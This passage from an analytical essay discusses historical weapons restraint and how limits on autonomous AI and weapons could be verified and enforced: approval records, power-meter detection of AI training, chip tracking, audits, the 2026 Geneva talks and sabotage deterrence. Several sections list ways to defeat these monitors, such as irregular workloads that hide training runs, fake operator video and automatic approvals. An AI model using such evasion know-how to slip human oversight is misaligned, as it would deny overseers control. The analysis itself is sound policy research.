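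A 2008 treaty did the same for most cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which fail to explode. The United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 of these small bombs in the Kosovo war of 1999, and even a 5 percent failure rate would have left 19,000 unexploded on the ground. By 2022 the treaty had 123 members and none had used the weapons, although several countries outside it had.

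Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put both treaties under pressure. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the mine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five countries border Russia, which still had an estimated 26 million antipersonnel mines. They had been members of the mine treaty for 13 to 22 years, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty has no rule allowing suspension and doesn't let a country at war leave until the war ends.

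Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine treaty, so the threat didn't lead every neighbor to leave. Far more members stayed than left, but most of those that stayed don't expect an invasion, so they have less to gain from mines. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states were still meeting in autumn 2026, in Laos about cluster munitions and in Geneva about autonomous weapons.

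### Edited embryos

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo, and the resulting person would pass the changes on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because such editing can damage other genes. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

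Grace considers human genetic manipulation a notable case because countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly coordinated to hold back. By 2020, about 75 countries had prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The temptation to use human genetic engineering may be weaker than it seems. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A government that wanted to engineer more intelligent citizens would have to wait about 20 years for them to grow up, and nobody knows how to do it safely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

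This restraint is also under pressure. In May 2025 three scientific and industry associations called for a ten-year moratorium. That October a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It said it would not try to start a pregnancy until it had shown that editing could be done safely. By the end of 2025 no other group had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo.

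### The cases side by side

The restraint that lasted longest usually cost little, or left the actor with another way to defend itself.

| Case | Value of what was given up | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Stigma | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Low in peacetime | One government and its lords | Easy in workshops, hard in villages | Swords, bows and old guns | Disputed | About 250, but not a true renunciation |
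| Gas in battle | Moderate, higher against unprotected people | Dozens | Use fairly easy, stocks hard | Explosives | Strong | About 100, with serious breaches |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Dozens | Hard | Nuclear and ordinary weapons | Very strong | About 50 for most states, none for the Soviet Union |
| Submarine attacks without warning | High | Several navies | Easy after an attack | Surface ships, which are easier to find | Moderate | Weeks of war |
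| Blinding lasers | Low | Many | Easy after use | Dazzlers and guns | Strong | 31 |
| Missile defence | Uncertain, high if it worked | Two at first | Easy by satellite | Threat of retaliation | Weak | 30 |
| Antipersonnel mines | Moderate, high for a country that fears invasion | Most armies | Use fairly easy, stocks hard | Artillery and mines that a soldier sets off | Strong | 27 for most members, 13 to 22 for the five that left |
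| Cluster munitions | High against spread-out forces | Dozens | Easy after use | Other shells and rockets | Fairly strong | 16 for most members |
| Edited embryos | No military value, uncertain for parents | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Embryo testing | Strong | About 10, with one known breach |

Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of a response in kind matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding, which makes little or no difference. Stigma alone doesn't explain why some limits lasted and others failed. The limits on submarines failed in both world wars, even though people strongly disapproved of sinking passenger ships and the sinking of the Lusitania in 1915 outraged the American public.

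None of the weapons in the table that states gave up and did not take up again could alone have let one major power defeat another. Nuclear weapons come closest to doing so, and no state that relies on them against a powerful enemy has given them up. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, but by then the Cold War was ending and the threats on its borders had faded.

### Temptations that left no record

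Restraint may have been more common than it looks from the historical record. A terrible weapon becomes widely known once a government builds it, but a proposal that an official rejected may survive only as a page in an archive. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 40 and gave up 60. If historians know about all 40 but only 20 of the 60, they will conclude that governments gave up a third of the technologies they considered, rather than 60 percent. Maas adds that people often assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

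Giving up a technology can also make it less attractive. AI Impacts reports that American safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear power plants tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Someone looking at nuclear power today might conclude there was never much to gain from it.

Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. Maas's list includes the Tokugawa firearms ban, which Japanese historians dispute. It also includes early electric cars. Maas attributes their failure to drivers seeing petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries were probably a major cause. States may also be most willing to sign treaties about weapons they don't want, so we can learn little about harder cases by counting successful treaties. And a state that appears to have given up a technology may still have a secret programme, as the Soviet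 Union did.

### Which cases resemble removing people from decisions

Unlike most of these weapons, autonomy is software, useful in almost every field, and a matter of degree. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late 1800s, which no state could have kept and which would have been hard to define. They think states can still limit particular military uses. But because autonomy is software, a weapon that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

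Poison gas is a poor comparison for autonomous AI. An army either uses gas or doesn't, and a government can keep its stocks away from the front. A commander can let software approve one more type of target without crossing such an obvious line. Embryo editing is also a poor comparison, because its benefits would take decades to appear, while an actor that takes people out of its decisions might gain within days.

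The submarine rules are a much closer parallel to limits on autonomous AI. They let navies keep their submarines but required a crew to stop and check each merchant ship before destroying it, which is a form of human review. Most crews could safely accept the delay in peacetime exercises, but in war it could get them killed. A rule that a person must approve every strike would face similar pressure in close air combat or missile defence, though much less in slower attacks.

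The mine treaty is also a close parallel because an antipersonnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, which attacks whoever steps on it without anyone choosing that person. The treaty allows similar mines if a soldier watches the area and sets them off. So for more than 25 years it has kept a person in the decision to use this kind of weapon among its members, although its purpose was to protect civilians. Soldiers who watch a minefield cost money, and a long border needs many of them, so a country that fears invasion has a strong reason to let the mines work alone.

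Maas found that states more easily gave up technologies that took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. Autonomous AI has none of these features. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which suggests that states would lose more by forgoing it than they did by forgoing gas or lasers. But a state that keeps people in its decisions can still use AI for nearly everything else, so it gives up only the extra gain from removing them.

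A state can also reverse this kind of restraint faster than most others. Dropping an approval rule for drones may take only new software and orders. A member leaving the mine treaty must give six months' notice, and Finland then needed new mines to replace those it had destroyed, so its neighbours had time to see the change coming.

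## Verifying and enforcing limits on autonomy

If voluntary restraint fails, as premise 5 claims, a balance among AI-augmented humans depends on limits that somebody can check and enforce. Checking a limit on autonomy is harder than finding a missile, because an inspector has to find out what people did. An inspector at an air base can count the drones but can't tell by looking at them whether a person has to approve their attacks, and the same drone may fly with an operator one day and without one the next.

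Inspecting the software would not solve this. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would consider such an inspection far too intrusive, and that they could load a different version as soon as the inspector left. A freight broker could likewise have ten reviewers working during the inspection and switch to automatic approval that evening.

Testing may be harder to hide. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, expected powerful autonomous weapons to need long trials in fully autonomous operation, which a state could hardly conceal. That argument is weaker now that developers do much of their testing in simulators. A state can also openly test autonomous missile defences while it prepares something else.

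### What inspectors learn besides

Inspections can also give away secrets. An inspector who searches a base for one banned weapon also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

In their model, a state that has promised not to arm decides in each period whether to try it secretly. It keeps the promise if

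δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new weapons, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

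Suppose δ is 0.9, *S* is 1, *G* is 2 and *k* is 0.05. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 18 percent. If cheating gets easier and the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, the chance of detection must be at least 57 percent. Removing an approval step may take one software update, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes years, so for the same gain a limit on autonomy needs much closer monitoring than a limit on nuclear weapons.

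Closer monitoring also helps the inspecting state in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below that level. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because its government feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

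Software for autonomous weapons is more like the armies than the warships, because an inspector who could read it would learn how a drone recognises targets and copes with jamming. Disclosure to an inspector is less of a problem for freight brokers, because a regulator doesn't compete with them and can promise to keep their prices secret.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Records of how a country uses its AI chips might also reveal how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis, and better AI would learn more from the same records. Fearing this, the country shares less, and its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more. Governments also have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The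 treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

### Catching a defector in time

A limit can stop a defector from dominating only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a regulator checks each freight broker once a year and needs six months to punish a violation. A broker could then operate without reviewers for up to 18 months, but it would probably not dominate the market by then. An army that removed its operators overnight and won the war in three weeks would have won long before enforcement this slow could punish it. If an AI laboratory has a breakout time of six months and a monitor needs one month to notice the violation, five months remain for a response.

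Daley points out that discovering a banned training run gives no warning if the model already exists and someone has copied it. Nobody can erase the laboratory staff's knowledge of how to build it, either.

Even so, Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else, both sides would gain from an agreement, however slowly one of them could respond to cheating. The slow side would be just as slow without the agreement, and the agreement saves both sides the cost of arming. But the balance would still be lost if the fast side cheated.

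### Proving that a person approved

Gubrud and Altmann would keep evidence of each human decision without interfering with the weapons themselves. When an operator orders an attack, a recorder stores the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record, and a "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates a hash of it. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can work out the record from it.

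The glass box stores the hash with the time and sends it to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes. When the information no longer helps the enemy, they request some of the original records and recalculate the hashes. If a hash doesn't match, somebody has changed the record. If the weapon fired before the command, no person ordered the shot.

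This mostly avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the hashes reveal nothing about the fighting. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every attack. If an army makes 100,000 drone attacks and 1 percent have no human approval, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one unapproved attack.

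An army could evade the system by using drones without glass boxes and denying that it owns them. It could also feed the recorder a fake video of an operator, because the hash proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study such cheating systematically. Jamming is a problem even for honest armies, because Altmann wants drones that destroy themselves in an attack to send their data back just beforehand, and a drone that has lost its link can't do that.

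The larger weakness is that a careless approval still produces a valid record. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each target and approves them all, every hash will match. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment, but no recorder can show what a commander was thinking. Their system could therefore detect an army that had removed people from targeting decisions but miss one whose officers routinely approved targets without judging them.

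The inspectors might also get the records up to a year late. Checks made that late could still deter a government that expects to face sanctions or a trial after the war, but not one that expects to win so completely that nobody can punish it.

### Counting and examining weapons

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounts. But Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in 2024, and those countries are unlikely to give them up.

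States could limit the number of drones instead. A country that was allowed 1,000 could still make all of them autonomous, so the limit wouldn't help others detect a defection. But it would make a defection less dangerous, because the country could attack with at most 1,000 drones. A country could get around the limit by hiding drones or arming civilian ones.

Drones also leave evidence in battle of whether they were autonomous. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage, and for hundreds of drones that adapt to events together. Investigators can also examine the wreckage. A drone that had no way to receive commands was almost certainly autonomous. If a drone has no chip designed for AI, that suggests it was not autonomous.

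An army could easily defeat several of these tests by adding a two-second delay before each shot or fitting a radio that nobody uses. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn doesn't expect such evidence to be conclusive, but thinks it could help when combined with intercepted orders and other intelligence.

### Watching chips and data centres

Most recent research on verification is about the computing power used for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might oversee any use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They would have to confirm that what a company declares is accurate and follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

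A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of secret projects in known data centres but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding the buildings. It also cautions that designing checks that a highly capable AI can't defeat may be very difficult.

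Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of monitoring, which can back each other up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think a cheater could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several hard problems.

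The power sensors have since improved. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this rhythm to detect them. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would be too high for constant use, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods and a data centre with no training runs would set off about three alarms a day.

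They also tested eight ways to hide training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously, which concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with false alarms in only 0.1 percent of cases. In small experiments, hiding this way also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. These results come from simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm can register as training.

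Detection within a day is fast enough for almost any plausible breakout time, but the meter detects training, which is a sign of capability rather than autonomy. A laboratory can train a huge model with people approving every important decision, or train nothing and let an existing model run the company. An autonomous drone may need only one small chip, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

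Security features inside chips might come closer to detecting autonomy. In principle, a chip could confirm that it ran a particular program and that the program waited for approval before each action. But a second program could send the approvals, so the chip would have to rely on another device to establish that they came from a person.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Auditors can find out more about human review than a chip can. If a clerk approves 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, the log will show an average of about 14 seconds for each. The auditor could also plant false invoices and count how many the clerk stops. A firm might respond by artificially delaying approvals or assigning its best reviewers during audits, so the tests would have to be frequent and unannounced.

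Whistleblowing needs little new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that its value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Reviewers dismissed by a firm are witnesses with little reason to stay loyal. If 50 former reviewers each have an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the firm, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If only three engineers know, each with the same 5 percent chance, it is 14 percent. Whistleblowing is therefore more likely to expose a firm that suddenly defects than a new company that never had reviewers.

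*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds sting operations against people who trade in banned chips. It treats interviews as a supplement to other checks. That seems right for autonomy too, because a dictatorship can imprison people who talk, and even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years.

| Method | What it can detect | How to evade it |
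|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of approval | Autonomy, months later | Unregistered weapons, fake operators, careless approval |
| Reaction speed and wreckage | Autonomy, with some uncertainty | Artificial delays, unused radios, self-destruction |
| Limits on weapons | Capability | Hidden or converted drones |
| Power meters | Training, a sign of capability | Irregular work, hidden data centres |
| Security features in chips | Capability, perhaps the presence of an approval step | Hacked chips, automatic approvals |
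| Audits with planted mistakes | Whether human review works | Extra care during audits |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Few accomplices, fear of punishment |

### Laws at home

The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Developers must also take account of people's tendency to trust machines too much. But in most cases the Act lets a system act first, as long as someone can intervene, so it can leave people on the loop. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

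The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act exempts military systems and wouldn't apply to software that sets freight prices, so it leaves out some of the decisions where competition puts the most pressure on people. It does require companies to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which would help an auditor find out how long each approval took.

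Aguirre's proposals in *Keep the Future Human* target more powerful systems. He would cap training at 10²⁷ calculations and the speed at which any AI system runs at 10²⁰ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors could check these caps with the methods for monitoring data centres, but the caps limit only capability, so a system within them could still be autonomous.

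His liability rule addresses autonomy more directly. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and could reduce their liability by making a system weaker, narrower or less autonomous. This would give companies a reason to keep people involved in decisions even if no inspector checks each one. Like other liability rules, it would do little to deter a company that can't pay for the damage.

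### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

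Most states supported a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30, states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and had dropped the prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

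The talks will therefore continue for two more years, and nobody has settled whether the result will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that others might be disappointed. States that want a ban could write their own treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

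Even if a ban were agreed, verifying compliance would remain a problem. Altmann (2024) was struck by how small a part verification played in the debate. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. States sometimes obey rules without oversight, as they have with blinding lasers, but they may be much more tempted to remove people from decisions than to use such lasers.

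### Fines, chips and sabotage

Fines may be enough to deter some companies. Breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. If it has a one in four chance of getting caught, even the maximum fine deters it only from violations that would earn it less than €75 million. Regulators can also take a system off the European market, which is a stronger threat to companies with many customers there but doesn't deter companies that have none.

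Governments can use export controls to deny chips to a foreign defector. This could lengthen the defector's breakout time by making it harder to run more copies of its AI, but the defector can still remove people from the systems it already has. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on advanced chips affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If inspectors could check how a buyer uses its chips, governments could punish violations more precisely.

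Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres, and that this threat would keep any state from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They thought it already described the situation between the great powers.

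Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival may not notice a dangerous AI project in time, and sabotage may only delay it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that states would have to agree on clear limits well before AI began to improve itself rapidly, because by then it might be too late to act. A state could also bomb a harmless data centre by mistake and start a war.

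Sabotage would be even less useful for stopping an actor from removing people from decisions. A rival can attack a large data centre, but an army may not need one to switch its drones to autonomous control, so the rival would have to attack the army itself.

### Who controls the enforcer?

An enforcer strong enough to stop any defector might use the same power to dominate everyone else. Suppose an international body could switch off advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Buterin would allow in an emergency. Whoever controlled that body could shut down competitors and leave friendly companies running. The balance would then depend on the enforcer's restraint, because no other actor would be strong enough to deter it.

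Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only very large uses of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose each of five members independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a justified action and a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive one. If three votes are enough, the body approves justified actions 94 percent of the time and abusive ones less than 1 percent of the time, which is better on both counts than one member deciding alone. If all five must agree, abuse becomes almost impossible, but the body approves only about a third of justified actions. The Geneva talks had the same difficulty with consensus. Voting also helps less if three members are close allies or depend on the same AI supplier.

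Voting also takes time. If a defector could win within a few days, the members might have to let the enforcer act before they had met, and perhaps let software decide when to act. Using software this way would remove people from one of the world's most important decisions, even though the enforcer's purpose is to keep people involved in everyone else's decisions.

How much power an enforcer needs depends on what it enforces. Most governments can already inspect and fine freight brokers, so requiring brokers to keep their reviewers would hardly change who holds power. A treaty body that collects hashes and requests records after a war would have little power, but it couldn't stop a defector during the war. An enforcer that had to keep people involved in every important decision in every company and army would need to watch nearly every computer in the world, which would threaten the balance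 more than most defectors would.
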